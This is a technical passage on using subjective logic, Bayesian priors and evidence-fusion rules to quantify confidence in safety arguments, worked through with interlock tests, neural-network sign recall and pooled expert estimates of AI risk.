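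The remedy is to choose the target before looking at the counts, and then measure how much of the Beta distribution meets it. For the cone detector, the probability that recall is at least 95% is about 0.93, and the probability that it is at least 96% is about 0.18. A small change in the target can therefore decide whether the evidence supports the claim, even though the triple from the counts stays the same. Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) note that it is often unclear how to choose such targets, or how a metric relates to the safety requirement.

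This calculation yields a single probability for the claim and doesn't divide it into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Herd and colleagues' method for GSN diagrams makes the step from evidence to claim explicit. The assessor gives one opinion about the claim assuming the evidence holds, and another assuming it doesn't. Both opinions usually have to come from someone's judgement.

### Asking experts for words

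Many parts of a safety argument have no counts to support them. For example, nobody can run repeated trials to test whether the team has identified every cause of overradiation. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic* (Pope and Jøsang, 2005) addresses a similar problem in intelligence work, where analysts have to combine measured data with judgements they would rather express in words. Jøsang's verbal scale runs from "absolutely not" through "chances about even" to "absolutely", and a second scale grades the assessor's confidence. Each pair of phrases, one from each scale, corresponds to an area of the opinion triangle.

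Herd, Zacchi and Burton use such scales in the roadworks example to rate the assumption that the camera works properly and the weather stays within the specification. They have no measurements, so they suppose that an expert calls the assumption very likely true, with high confidence. The scales turn this into (0.874, 0.051, 0.075). With W = 2, this rating is equivalent to about 23 favourable observations and 1.4 unfavourable ones. Experts can then check whether they really know as much about this camera as they would after about 25 relevant trials.

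The same words can mean very different things on another scale. Cyra and Górski define confidence as b + d, the share of the weight committed to belief or disbelief, and space their six levels evenly from 0 to 1. On their scale, "with high confidence" means 0.6. This leaves u at 0.4, which is more than five times the uncertainty in the camera example and corresponds to only three observations. An assessor who uses words should therefore print the numbers beside them, because two reviewers who agree on the phrase may otherwise disagree widely about the evidence.

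Verbal scales do have advantages. Experts will answer in words when they would refuse to make up a number, and a coarse scale doesn't imply more precision than they have. Cyra and Górski also have assessors rate the reasoning separately from the evidence, so that a sound test report doesn't automatically lead to a high rating for every conclusion drawn from it.

Lohn would ask experts for the numbers directly, using two questions. The first is how certain the expert is that the event will happen. The second might be how plausible the event is, or what fraction of the information needed for the judgement the expert has. If experts give only one answer, as the concerned group did with its 0.25, the analyst has to guess the rest of the triple.

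An expert can misjudge what the evidence supports, whichever format the assessor chooses. Pope and Jøsang retell an example about krypton, a gas that might suggest a uranium enrichment programme if detected in an oil-producing country. But engineers also use krypton to check pipelines for leaks, so it would probably be detected there anyway. Their method therefore has analysts judge how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. Safety assessors can do the same with a clean test report, which is weak evidence that the timer interlock works if a faulty one would probably have passed too.

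### Counting defeaters

An assessor can also count how many defeaters, or stated reasons for doubt, the team has ruled out. AutoFOCUS, a modelling tool from the Munich research institute fortiss, automates an approach by Duan and colleagues. *Quantitative Assessment of Assurance Cases*, from fortiss, explains that users enter the number of defeaters ruled out and the total number for each claim at the bottom of a GSN diagram, and can give some claims more weight than others. The tool calculates the numbers for the higher claims as weighted sums and colours them from red for high disbelief to green for high belief. In the example, the top claim scores 15 of 29.

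This is attractive because a team can do it without test statistics and has to write its doubts down. Converting the result into a triple is harder, because it depends on how the 14 remaining defeaters are interpreted. If they count as evidence against the claim, the formulas with W = 2 give (0.48, 0.45, 0.06), which is close to the split opinion for an interlock whose test results disagree. But if the team just hasn't examined those doubts yet, they should count as uncertainty, and something like (15/29, 0, 14/29), or (0.52, 0, 0.48), would be a fairer description.

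Because open doubts count as disbelief, a team that lists 29 doubts and resolves none of them ends up with (0, 0.94, 0.06), almost complete disbelief, even though it has learned nothing new about the system. A team could also raise its score by splitting an easy doubt into five. Ruling out all 29 doubts would still leave u at 0.06, no matter how many other causes the team missed.

An older method reports such counts as fractions. Herd and Burton (2024) point out in *Can you trust your ML metrics?* that ruling out three of five defeaters doesn't mean 60% confidence. They regard the fraction as a relative measure of an argument's strength that shouldn't be combined with directly measured quantities such as recall. Defeater counts are probably best for tracking one team's progress on one argument. For the triple, it is safer to judge each open defeater separately and to enter disbelief only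 where somebody has found counter-evidence.

### Discounting an unreliable source

So far the triple has taken the evidence at face value. Lohn considers an expert whose triple for an AI catastrophe is (0.2, 0.8, 0), and an analyst who thinks this expert only 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies belief and disbelief by 0.3 and moves everything else into uncertainty:

(0.2 × 0.3, 0.8 × 0.3, 1 − 0.3) = (0.06, 0.24, 0.7)

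More generally, if t is the analyst's belief that the source is reliable, the new triple is

b′ = t·b, d′ = t·d, u′ = 1 − t·(b + d)

The base rate stays the same. Distrusting the source has the same effect as knowing little about it, since both lower t and add to uncertainty.

Discounting can raise the projected probability even when the expert was fairly reassuring. In Lohn's example, the expert's projected probability was 0.2. With a base rate of 0.5, discounting raises it to 0.41, because the analyst relies less on the expert and more on the base rate. The higher figure is reasonable only if a base rate of 0.5 is reasonable.

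Someone also has to supply the 30%. Lohn suggests this may be easier than judging the claim itself, as it can be with a courtroom witness. But an expert on unprecedented events often has no track record, so the reliability figure may be as much of a guess as the original probability.

### When the test data may be unrepresentative

A dataset can be an unreliable source too. Herd and Burton trained a neural network on photographs of German traffic signs and measured how well it recognised roadworks signs, which mark places where an automated car has to hand control back to its driver. The network recognised 470 of 480, a recall of 98%, which gives a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. They then used further measurements as opinions about how far to trust this recall figure.

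They start with calibration, which is how well the network's stated confidence matches its actual results. Calibration was good, with a belief of 0.995, and discounting by that figure gives (0.971, 0.021, 0.010). (Their formula gives an uncertainty of 0.004 for the calibration opinion, not the 0.0002 they print, but this hardly affects the result.) The lower end of the 95% interval for recall is now 94%, and they recommend assuming that recall is no higher than that.

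Their next discount is for coverage, the share of the specified driving conditions, such as rain at night or an icy road, that the dataset includes. They assume a range of values for coverage instead of measuring it. The lower end of the interval falls to about 0.91 at 99% coverage and to about 0.70 at 90%, so a dataset that omits a tenth of the conditions leaves much uncertainty about the network's real performance, however well it did on the photographs.

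The upper end rises to 1.00 at the same time, which shows a limit of the method. Discounting reduces belief and disbelief in the same proportion, so it can't represent a suspicion that the missing conditions are the hard ones. If the dataset has no photographs of snow-covered signs, most engineers would expect the true recall to be lower than the measured recall, and they would have to add disbelief to represent that expectation. Herd and Burton call for empirical work on whether the discounted distributions match the actual statistical uncertainty.

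### Scaling the evidence instead

Herd and Burton's original triple rested on 480 observations. After discounting for calibration, the triple has u at 0.010, which corresponds to only about 200 observations, so a loss of half a percent in trust removed more than half of the evidence.

Škorić and colleagues object to the standard discounting rule because, when a source has a great deal of evidence, the amount that survives discounting depends almost entirely on how far the analyst trusts the source, and hardly at all on how much evidence the source had. They also show that the result depends on whether the analyst discounts the evidence before or after it is added up. In their example, Bob studies the medicinal qualities of chocolate on Monday and again on Tuesday, and Alice's belief in Bob's reliability is 0.6. If she discounts each day's opinion and then adds up the evidence, she gets (0.314,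 0.341, 0.345). If Bob adds up the same evidence first and she discounts the total, she gets (0.227, 0.324, 0.449).

In their alternative, Evidence-Based Subjective Logic, Alice discounts Bob's evidence counts, r and s, by multiplying them by a factor between 0 and 1, and then recalculates the triple. With a factor of 0.6 she gets (0.36, 0.51, 0.13) in either order. The rule can't discount the opinion of Lohn's expert, which has no uncertainty. Such an opinion corresponds to infinite evidence, and 30% of infinity is still infinite, so the expert's triple would stay at (0.2, 0.8, 0). Škorić and colleagues therefore exclude opinions with no uncertainty.

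The two rules give very different results for large datasets. The table shows both results for the cone detector when the assessor's trust in the test images is 0.9.

| Treatment | b | d | u | Equivalent observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2,440 |
| Standard discount | 0.860 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 18 |
| Scaled evidence | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 2,196 |

Which of these is right depends on what might be wrong with the images. If a random tenth of the labels are worthless, each observation is worth a little less, so scaling the evidence makes sense. If there is a 10% chance that the whole set fails to resemble real roads, that fault would affect all 2,440 observations, and collecting more images of the same kind won't reduce the doubt. The standard rule reflects this by keeping u at 0.1 or above however large the dataset grows, whereas scaling the evidence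 would let the assessor overcome the doubt with more of the same images.

The standard rule is therefore better for unrepresentative data, despite the objection. The assessor should add up all the evidence that shares the fault and then discount it once, which is the order standard subjective logic prescribes for Alice.

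## Choosing the base rate when evidence is thin or absent

When somebody asks for a single probability, the base rate a determines how much of the uncertainty u counts in the claim's favour. With no evidence, the projected probability P = b + a·u, where b is belief, reduces to P = a. As evidence comes in, u shrinks and the base rate matters less. If two assessors have the same belief, disbelief and uncertainty but different base rates, their projected probabilities differ by u times the gap between their base rates.

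The table shows this for the claim that the timer interlock will work on the next demand, when it has passed every test so far and W = 2.

| Favourable observations | u | P with a = 0.5 | P with a = 0.1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

After 100 tests, the choice of base rate hardly affects the probability that the system will handle the next demand correctly. Its effect on a claim about the failure rate fades more slowly, because the base rate also sets the starting shape of the Beta distribution. With a base rate of 0.1 for passing a test, 100 tests without a failure give a probability of 0.33 that the failure rate is below 1%, compared with the earlier 0.64 for a base rate of 0.5.

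### One half by default

By default, Jøsang gives each of k possible outcomes a base rate of 1/k. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. A true-or-false claim therefore gets a base rate of 0.5. With a prior weight of W = 2, this gives the formula already used for the coin, (r + 1) / (r + s + 2), known as Laplace's rule of succession. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* keeps this default unless domain knowledge justifies another base rate or prior weight.

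Using the pignistic probability also means choosing a base rate of 0.5, because it splits the uncertainty equally between the claim being true and being false. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) includes an example with a belief of 0.74 and a pignistic probability of 0.83. A base rate of 0.1 would have given 0.76.

The default base rate is a problem because it depends on how somebody lists the outcomes. If the outcomes for an airport x-ray machine are "safe" and "unsafe", "safe" gets 1/2. If somebody splits "unsafe" into "unsafe in a way the operator would notice" and "unsafe in a way nobody would notice", "safe" gets 1/3, even though the machine hasn't changed.

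Jøsang has a similar example with an urn whose balls each carry one of three markings. The base rate for the first marking is 1/3, and it stays at 1/3 when Jøsang merges the other two markings into one category. After six draws with the first marking and two without it, the projected probability of the first marking is 2/3, whether or not the other two are merged. But someone who had started with two categories would have used a base rate of 1/2 and got 0.7. Carrying the base rate over keeps one person's answers consistent, but that person still has to choose which categories to start with.

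The prior weight is open to the same dispute. *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) lists several standard priors for someone with no initial bias. For a true-or-false claim, their weights are 0 (Haldane), 1 (Perks and Jeffreys) and 2 (Bayes and Laplace). After ten passes and no failures, these give probabilities of 1, 0.95 and 0.92 respectively. Haldane's prior gives 1 after even a single pass, which is too confident for a safety claim.

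### Frequencies from similar systems

If there is a reference class, meaning a group of similar cases with known outcomes, the frequency of the outcome in that group is a better base rate than the default. Jøsang gives the example of a patient at a clinic. Before any test, the default gives a 0.5 probability that the patient has a particular infection, which is far too high for most diseases. The frequency of the infection in the local population is a much better starting point.

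For the interlock, the assessor could use the share of earlier interlocks that worked, but would still have to choose which ones to count. Suppose 90% of all new interlocks work, but only three of the five from this supplier have worked. The narrower class is more relevant but contains very few cases. With no tests, the projected probability is 0.9 or 0.6 depending on the class, and after ten clean tests it is 0.98 or 0.93.

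For a new technology, people may not agree on any reference class. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that the difficulty of choosing one is a matter of degree. Car insurers' risk estimates differ by perhaps 20% depending on which past dataset they use, which is accurate enough for their business. The choice is harder in geopolitics. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock noted that a Greek exit from the euro could be grouped with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. The essay rejects all of these because none bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

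When evidence is this thin, the projected probability depends almost entirely on the base rate. Lohn's triple for AI-caused extinction assigns 0.001 to belief, 0.003 to disbelief and 0.996 to uncertainty. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Using these figures as base rates gives projected probabilities of about 3% and 0.5%, compared with 50% under the default base rate. Belief contributes 0.1 percentage points to each of these probabilities, and the rest comes from the base rate.

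Those forecasts would make poor base rates anyway. The forecasters had already weighed the evidence, so an analyst who adds it as belief and disbelief counts it twice.

In Jøsang's form, Lohn's estimate for the half-seen die also uses the same data twice, because the three visible faces supply both the triple and the base rate. An assessor who did the same for an interlock that has passed its only test would get a probability of 1, as with Haldane's prior.

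The assessor can avoid counting the same evidence twice by using records of other interlocks to set the base rate and tests of this interlock to set belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If the supplier's records include this unit's tests, the assessor has to remove them before setting the base rate.

### A deliberately pessimistic value

A regulator may prefer a low base rate, such as 0.1, because approving an unsafe machine does more harm than delaying a safe one. This choice is easy to explain and hard for a manufacturer to exploit, but it has little effect when W = 2. A base rate of 0.1 is then equivalent to starting with 0.2 successes and 1.8 failures, so 16 clean tests raise P to 0.9, compared with eight at the default base rate of 0.5.

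An assessor with good reason to be pessimistic should therefore raise the prior weight W as well. Jøsang allows a larger W to include an expert's prior information. With a = 0.1 and W = 20, a hundred clean tests raise P only to 0.85, compared with 0.98 when W = 2.

The wording of the claim also affects whether a low base rate is pessimistic. A base rate of 0.1 is cautious for "the interlock works", but it is reckless for "the interlock has no effect on the dose", because it means assuming, before seeing any evidence, that the interlock probably does have an effect.

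### Leaving the base rate out

The assessor can also decline to choose a base rate and report only the interval from b to b + u. The statistician Peter Walley derived the same interval from two principles about ignorance. The symmetry principle is that someone who knows nothing should not favour any outcome over another. The embedding principle is that the probability of an event should not depend on which list of outcomes it appears in.

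No single probability can satisfy both symmetry and embedding. Symmetry requires "safe" to have probability 1/2 when two outcomes are listed and 1/3 when three are listed, while embedding requires the probability to be the same in both cases. Walley proved that only one coherent model meets both principles, as *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2007) explains. That model gives every event that is neither impossible nor certain a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, which is a vacuous opinion without its base rate.

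However, someone who represents total ignorance by admitting every conceivable prior never learns anything, because some of those priors will barely change no matter how much data arrives. Walley's practical solution, the imprecise Dirichlet model, admits fewer priors. For a true-or-false claim, it uses all the Beta distributions with a fixed weight s and a starting mean anywhere between 0 and 1. *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (2009) points out that this model still satisfies both principles for the next observation before any data arrive, yet allows learning from data.

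Guo, Wan and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making*, give the resulting bounds. After n favourable observations out of N, they are

lower = n / (N + s), upper = (n + s) / (N + s)

If s equals W, these bounds are b and b + u, so the interval has width u. Leaving out the base rate therefore gives the full range of probabilities that base rates from 0 to 1 would produce. For the interlock, ten clean tests give an interval from 0.83 to 1, and a hundred give 0.98 to 1.

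This interval does not necessarily contain the true success rate. Guo and colleagues give the example of drawing the one black ball from a bag that also holds nine red ones. With s = 2, the interval for black is then 1/3 to 1, although the true frequency is 1/10. Similarly, an interlock that works on only one demand in ten might pass its first test, and the interval would then exclude its true success rate.

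The interval also depends on the prior weight, s, which Walley suggested setting between 1 and 2. But *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) finds that a model with s = 2 learns too fast when no failures have been observed. In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several redundant components together. Such failures are rare, so a plant can go a long time without one even if the danger is real.

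That paper also describes a compromise between using a single base rate and allowing every possible one. The assessor gives a range for the base rate and a range for the weight, W, and calculates the lowest and highest results. Suppose past records put the base rate between 0.05 and 0.2, and the assessor lets W vary from 2 to 10. If the interlock passes one test in ten, which is consistent with the records, the projected probability lies between 0.075 and 0.15. If it passes all ten, the range is 0.525 to 0.867. The second range is much wider because the test results conflict with the records, and the assessor doesn't yet know which to trust. An ordinary opinion with W = 2 would have an uncertainty of 0.17 in both cases, so it can't show this conflict.

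### Stating only part of a prior

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a way to limit the influence of the prior within ordinary probability. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), it addresses the difficulty of getting an assessor to state a prior that captures all of their beliefs and nothing more, and it prevents dangerously optimistic claims.

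In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only what the evidence justifies, for example 90% confidence that the software fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. Infinitely many distributions fit that statement. The method searches all of them and reports the worst result that any of them gives after the tests. This avoids picking a particular family of distributions, which *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) argues is questionable when there are few or no recorded failures. That criticism applies to the Beta distributions that Jøsang and Walley both rely on.

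*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives this worst case for the probability that software will handle its next demands correctly. The table applies the result to the 90% statement above and compares the worst-case probability with the lower end of Walley's interval for s = 2.

| Clean tests | Worst case given the 90% statement | Lower end of Walley's interval |
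|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.899 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.995 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.9986 | 0.98 |

The "conservative" figures are higher because the 90% statement is strong, and the assessor has to be able to defend it. If the assessor removes the statement and allows any prior at all, the worst case is zero however many tests the software has passed. Walley's model reaches 0.83 after ten tests without such a statement, but only by assuming a Beta distribution and a small weight. Each method needs some assumption for test results to change its estimate. Sometimes the assumptions that people can defend are too weak to be useful. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), for example, cites work on autonomous vehicles that identified circumstances where road testing could never demonstrate the required safety.

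Salako and Muhammad stress that this conservatism is "relative, not absolute". The worst prior for predicting the next demand differs from the worst prior for setting a limit on the failure rate. A cautious assessor should therefore decide exactly which claim to assess before looking for a conservative prior. Salako and Muhammad also note that small departures from the assumption of independent tests can change the results significantly.

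### When finding nothing is evidence

A clean result from a search that would probably have found a fault is evidence and belongs in belief. Assessors sometimes treat "we found no problem" as a lack of evidence, leave u at 1 and use the base rate as the answer, which is right if nobody looked.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking how well evidence discriminates, with measures such as one from the statistician I. J. Good:

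log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose two teams, one thorough and one hurried, look for unidentified causes of overradiation in an x-ray machine, and neither finds any. If such a cause existed, the thorough team would have a 90% chance of finding it and the hurried team a 10% chance. If neither team raises false alarms, the thorough team's clean report is ten times as likely when the machine has no such cause as when it has one. For the hurried team, the ratio is only about 1.1. If the probability that there is no such cause starts at 0.5, the thorough search raises it to 0.91 and the hurried one to 0.53. If it starts at 0.1, the thorough search raises it to 0.53 and the hurried one to 0.11.

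It is tempting to turn the thorough search into the triple (0.9, 0, 0.1), with belief equal to the detection rate. With a base rate of 0.1, this gives a projected probability of 0.91, far above the 0.53 that Bayes' rule gives. The error is to ignore what the clean report says about the search. If a fault was likely to begin with, a clean report is a reason to suspect that the team missed it. To match Bayes' rule, an assessor with no counter-evidence can work out the updated probability P first and then set

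b = (P − a) / (1 − a)

This gives a belief of 0.47 when the base rate is 0.1 and 0.82 when it is 0.5, with the rest left as uncertainty.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* raises confidence in a traffic-cone detector while a monitor records no violations. This is reasonable for video frames that contain cones, but frames of an empty road should not raise it, because a detector that missed every cone would pass those too.

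### Twenty unknown subclaims

Base rates that look harmless one at a time can produce a strange result together. Suppose a top claim is true only if 20 independent subclaims are all true, and nobody has any evidence about any of them. Each subclaim has a vacuous opinion with a base rate of 0.5. Subjective logic's multiplication operator, which combines opinions about claims that must all hold, multiplies the base rates. The top claim's opinion is also vacuous, and its base rate is

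0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

Although nobody has tested anything, the projected probability that the system is safe is about one in a million, and the probability that at least one subclaim is false is 0.999999.

Jøsang regards this behaviour as correct and criticises three-valued logic for lacking it. In that logic, a conjunction of any number of unknown statements is unknown. But someone who can't say whether one toss of a fair coin will land heads should still be nearly certain that the tosses in a long run won't all land heads.

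The coin example works because we know that a fair coin lands heads half the time and that the tosses are independent. For the subclaims, we use 0.5 because we know nothing about them, and we only assume independence. If one team's competence decided whether all 20 subclaims were true or false together, the joint base rate would be 0.5 instead of about one in a million. The joint base rate also depends on how the author divided the top claim. With two subclaims instead of 20, it would be 0.25. This is the partition problem again, and it can arise each time the author of a safety case divides a claim.

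An assessor can also choose a base rate for the top claim first and then derive the base rates of its subclaims. If the top claim has a base rate of 0.5 and requires 20 independent subclaims to all be true, each subclaim needs a base rate of about 0.966. These base rates are consistent, but few people would call 0.966 a neutral starting point for a subclaim they know nothing about.

Evidence reduces the influence of the base rate, but much more slowly here than for a single claim. In the next table, each subclaim is that one component will work on its next demand, and each component has passed the same number of tests.

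| Clean tests of each component | Top claim, all a = 0.5 | Top claim, all a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1 in a million | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

After a hundred tests, the choice of base rate changes the probability of each subclaim by less than 0.01 but that of the top claim by 0.12. Bloomfield and Rushby found a related problem with multiplying ordinary probabilities from the subclaims up to the top claim. Confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the argument, so they no longer recommend the method for general use.

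### Is the base rate just an arbitrary prior?

The base rate, a, arguably brings back the arbitrary prior that the triple was meant to avoid. An assessor with no evidence sets u to 1 but still has to supply a number for a. Jøsang accepts that base rates for events that happen only once often come from intuition and can be very uncertain. An opinion cannot record that uncertainty, because a is a single exact number. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* suggests that trust discounting could represent doubts about the prior, but does not develop the idea.

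The usual reply is that the base rate is now visible, so a reader who disagrees with it can substitute their own and recalculate in seconds.

This is a good reason to publish the whole opinion, but it gives subjective logic little advantage over a Bayesian analysis that publishes its prior and data. The assumptions are also only partly visible, because reports often leave the prior weight W at 2 without comment, and a large argument may contain dozens of base rates that no reader will vary by hand. The assessor should therefore record where each base rate came from and recalculate the top claim with the lowest and highest values that somebody could reasonably defend. For a subclaim with no evidence and no agreed reference class, those values may be close to 0 and 1.

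## Combining sources that agree, overlap or conflict

An assessor often has several opinions about one claim, perhaps from two test teams and an outside expert. Jøsang calls merging them into a single opinion "fusion". The right fusion rule depends mainly on whether the sources have separate evidence. Two teams together know more than either does alone if each ran its own tests, but may not if they read the same test log.

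### Separate evidence

For independent sources, the usual rule is cumulative fusion, which amounts to adding up the evidence. If the two opinions are (b₁, d₁, u₁) and (b₂, d₂, u₂), the fused opinion is

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

d = (d₁u₂ + d₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

u = u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂)

The formula multiplies each source's belief by the other source's uncertainty, so the less uncertain source has more influence.

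Suppose one team's opinion about the timer interlock is (0.8, 0, 0.2) and another's is (0, 0.5, 0.5). The denominator is 0.2 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.6, and the fused opinion is about (0.67, 0.17, 0.17). With a prior weight of W = 2, the first team's opinion corresponds to eight favourable observations and the second's to two unfavourable ones. Dividing 8, 2 and W by their total of 12 gives the same fused opinion. If both teams use the same base rate, cumulative fusion is therefore an ordinary Bayesian update of a Beta distribution.

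Fusing an opinion with a vacuous one leaves it unchanged, because a vacuous opinion represents no evidence. A source with no uncertainty overrides any source that has some, because zero uncertainty corresponds to infinite evidence. For example, an expert who reports (0.2, 0.8, 0) would override a hundred thousand test results.

Cumulative fusion can also hide a disagreement. Here one team saw eight passes and the other saw two failures, but the fused opinion, (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), is the same as if a single team had seen eight passes in ten tests. If two failures fell at random among ten tests, both would land in the second team's two tests only once in 45 times. The teams were probably testing different things, such as two versions of the interlock, and the assessor should find out before fusing their results.

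### Shared evidence

Herd and colleagues treat two opinions as independent if they are based on "distinct bodies of information". They admit that real safety arguments often don't meet this condition, for instance when several metrics come from the same dataset or AI model, and they leave a systematic treatment to future work.

Treating shared evidence as separate makes the uncertainty too small. Suppose the interlock passes 100 tests without a failure, and three consultants each report an opinion of (0.98, 0, 0.02) based on the same test log. Cumulative fusion treats the three reports as 300 tests and cuts the uncertainty from 0.02 to 0.007. The error matters more for a claim about the failure rate, because the two redundant reports raise the probability that the rate is below 1% from 0.64 to 0.95, enough to pass a 95% threshold.

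Averaging fusion avoids this by averaging the counts instead of adding them:

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂)

u = 2u₁u₂ / (u₁ + u₂)

Disbelief follows the same formula as belief. When all three consultants hold the same opinion, averaging returns that opinion.

Weighted fusion also averages the counts, but gives each source a weight of 1 − u, so a source with little evidence has little influence. It suits a panel whose members review the same material but don't all understand it equally well. The table compares the three rules on the two teams' opinions, then on the first team's opinion and a vacuous one.

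| Rule | When to use it | Fusing (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) | Fusing (0.8, 0, 0.2) and (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Separate evidence | (0.67, 0.17, 0.17) | (0.80, 0, 0.20) |
| Averaging | Shared evidence, equally good judges | (0.57, 0.14, 0.29) | (0.67, 0, 0.33) |
| Weighted | Shared evidence, unequal judges | (0.64, 0.10, 0.26) | (0.80, 0, 0.20) |

In a worked example by Herd and colleagues, two subclaims support the claim that engineers have dealt with a hazard, but one has no evidence yet, so its opinion is vacuous. Cumulative fusion leaves the other subclaim's opinion unchanged at (0.86, 0, 0.14). Averaging would weaken it to about (0.75, 0, 0.25) just because the argument includes a subclaim without evidence.

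None of these rules handles partial overlap well. If two teams each report 100 clean tests and 60 of the tests are the same, there are 140 distinct tests. Cumulative fusion counts 200, which puts the probability that the failure rate is below 1% at 0.87 instead of 0.76. Averaging counts 100, which puts it at 0.64. The best remedy is to check the records and count each test once. If the records are unavailable, averaging at least errs towards more uncertainty.

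### Witnesses and Dempster's rule

Dempster-Shafer theory combines independent sources by multiplying chances instead of adding counts. Lohn illustrates this by adding a second witness to the murder case. Mrs. Peacock, who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard, while Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. Their accusations conflict, so they cannot both be reliable.

| Mrs. Peacock | Miss Scarlett | Chance | Conclusion |
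|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Reliable | 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |
| Reliable | Unreliable | 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard is guilty |
| Unreliable | Reliable | 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum is guilty |
| Unreliable | Unreliable | 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Undecided |

Dempster's rule removes the impossible case, whose chance of 0.60 is the conflict, K. It then divides the other three chances by their total, 0.40, which gives a belief of 0.5 in Mustard's guilt and 0.375 in Plum's, with 0.125 left undecided.

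For two opinions about a true-or-false claim, the same steps give

K = b₁d₂ + d₁b₂

b = (b₁b₂ + b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / (1 − K)

u = u₁u₂ / (1 − K)

For the two interlock teams, this gives (0.67, 0.17, 0.17), the same result as cumulative fusion. The two rules match whenever one source has only favourable evidence and the other has only unfavourable evidence.

Dempster's rule and cumulative fusion give different results when the sources agree. If both teams hold (0.8, 0, 0.2), Dempster's rule gives (0.96, 0, 0.04) and cumulative fusion gives (0.89, 0, 0.11). Dempster's rule treats each 0.2 as the chance that a witness is unreliable, and two such witnesses are both unreliable 4% of the time. Cumulative fusion treats each opinion as eight favourable tests, and 16 tests leave an uncertainty of 2/18. So Dempster's rule suits testimony whose reliability somebody has judged, and cumulative fusion suits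 test counts.

### When two experts nearly contradict each other

Dempster's rule can give startling results when sources conflict strongly. Lohn acknowledges that some combinations are paradoxical and cites Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic. In Zadeh's best-known example, two doctors examine the same patient. One assigns 0.99 to meningitis, the other assigns 0.99 to concussion, and both assign 0.01 to a brain tumour.

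Each doctor has ruled out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only possibility they both allow. Multiplying their values for it gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the remaining 0.9999 is the conflict, K. Dempster's rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, so it makes the tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

A defender of Dempster's rule can reply that this result follows from the inputs, because if both doctors are perfectly reliable, a tumour is the only diagnosis left, and Bayes' rule would give the same result. But nobody should trust both doctors completely after they disagree this badly. Even a modest discount, to 90% reliability for each doctor, removes the paradox, since Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, and leaves 0.05 undecided.

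Ronald Yager changed the rule itself, moving the conflict into uncertainty instead of dividing by 1 − K. Belief in the tumour is then 0.0001, with 0.9999 undecided. For the murder, belief is 0.2 in Mustard's guilt and 0.15 in Plum's, with 0.65 undecided. With three or more sources, the assessor should combine them all before moving the conflict, so that the answer doesn't depend on their order.

Philippe Smets's transferable belief model keeps the conflict as a separate quantity by assigning the 0.9999 to the empty set, which stands for none of the listed diagnoses. A large value there suggests that one of the doctors is wrong, or that the patient has a condition neither considered.

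Smets's approach is probably more useful for a safety case because it keeps conflict separate from missing evidence. Guo and colleagues call the first discord, where sources support rival answers, and the second vacuity. Yager's rule adds both to the uncertainty u, so a reader who sees an uncertainty of 0.65 can't tell whether to collect more evidence or to find out which source is wrong. Assessors who prefer Yager's or Dempster's rule can show the difference by reporting K, the amount of conflict, beside the triple.

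### Pooling estimates of AI risk

Lohn applies these rules to two hypothetical experts who are 15% and 20% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe. The result depends heavily on whether the experts meant the remaining 85% and 80% as uncertainty or as confidence that no catastrophe will happen. Lohn also considers an analyst who assumes the second meaning but thinks each expert is only 30% reliable.

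Dempster's and Yager's rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling. With two equally weighted experts, the analyst multiplies their beliefs and takes the square root, does the same for their disbeliefs and for their uncertainties, and then rescales the three results to add to one. Lohn applies this formula only to the last pair in the table. The other two pooled triples come from applying it to the remaining pairs.

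| Meaning of the remaining weight | Dempster | Yager | Logarithmic pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | (0.320, 0, 0.680) | (0.320, 0, 0.680) | (0.174, 0, 0.826) |
| Disbelief | (0.042, 0.958, 0) | (0.030, 0.680, 0.290) | (0.174, 0.826, 0) |
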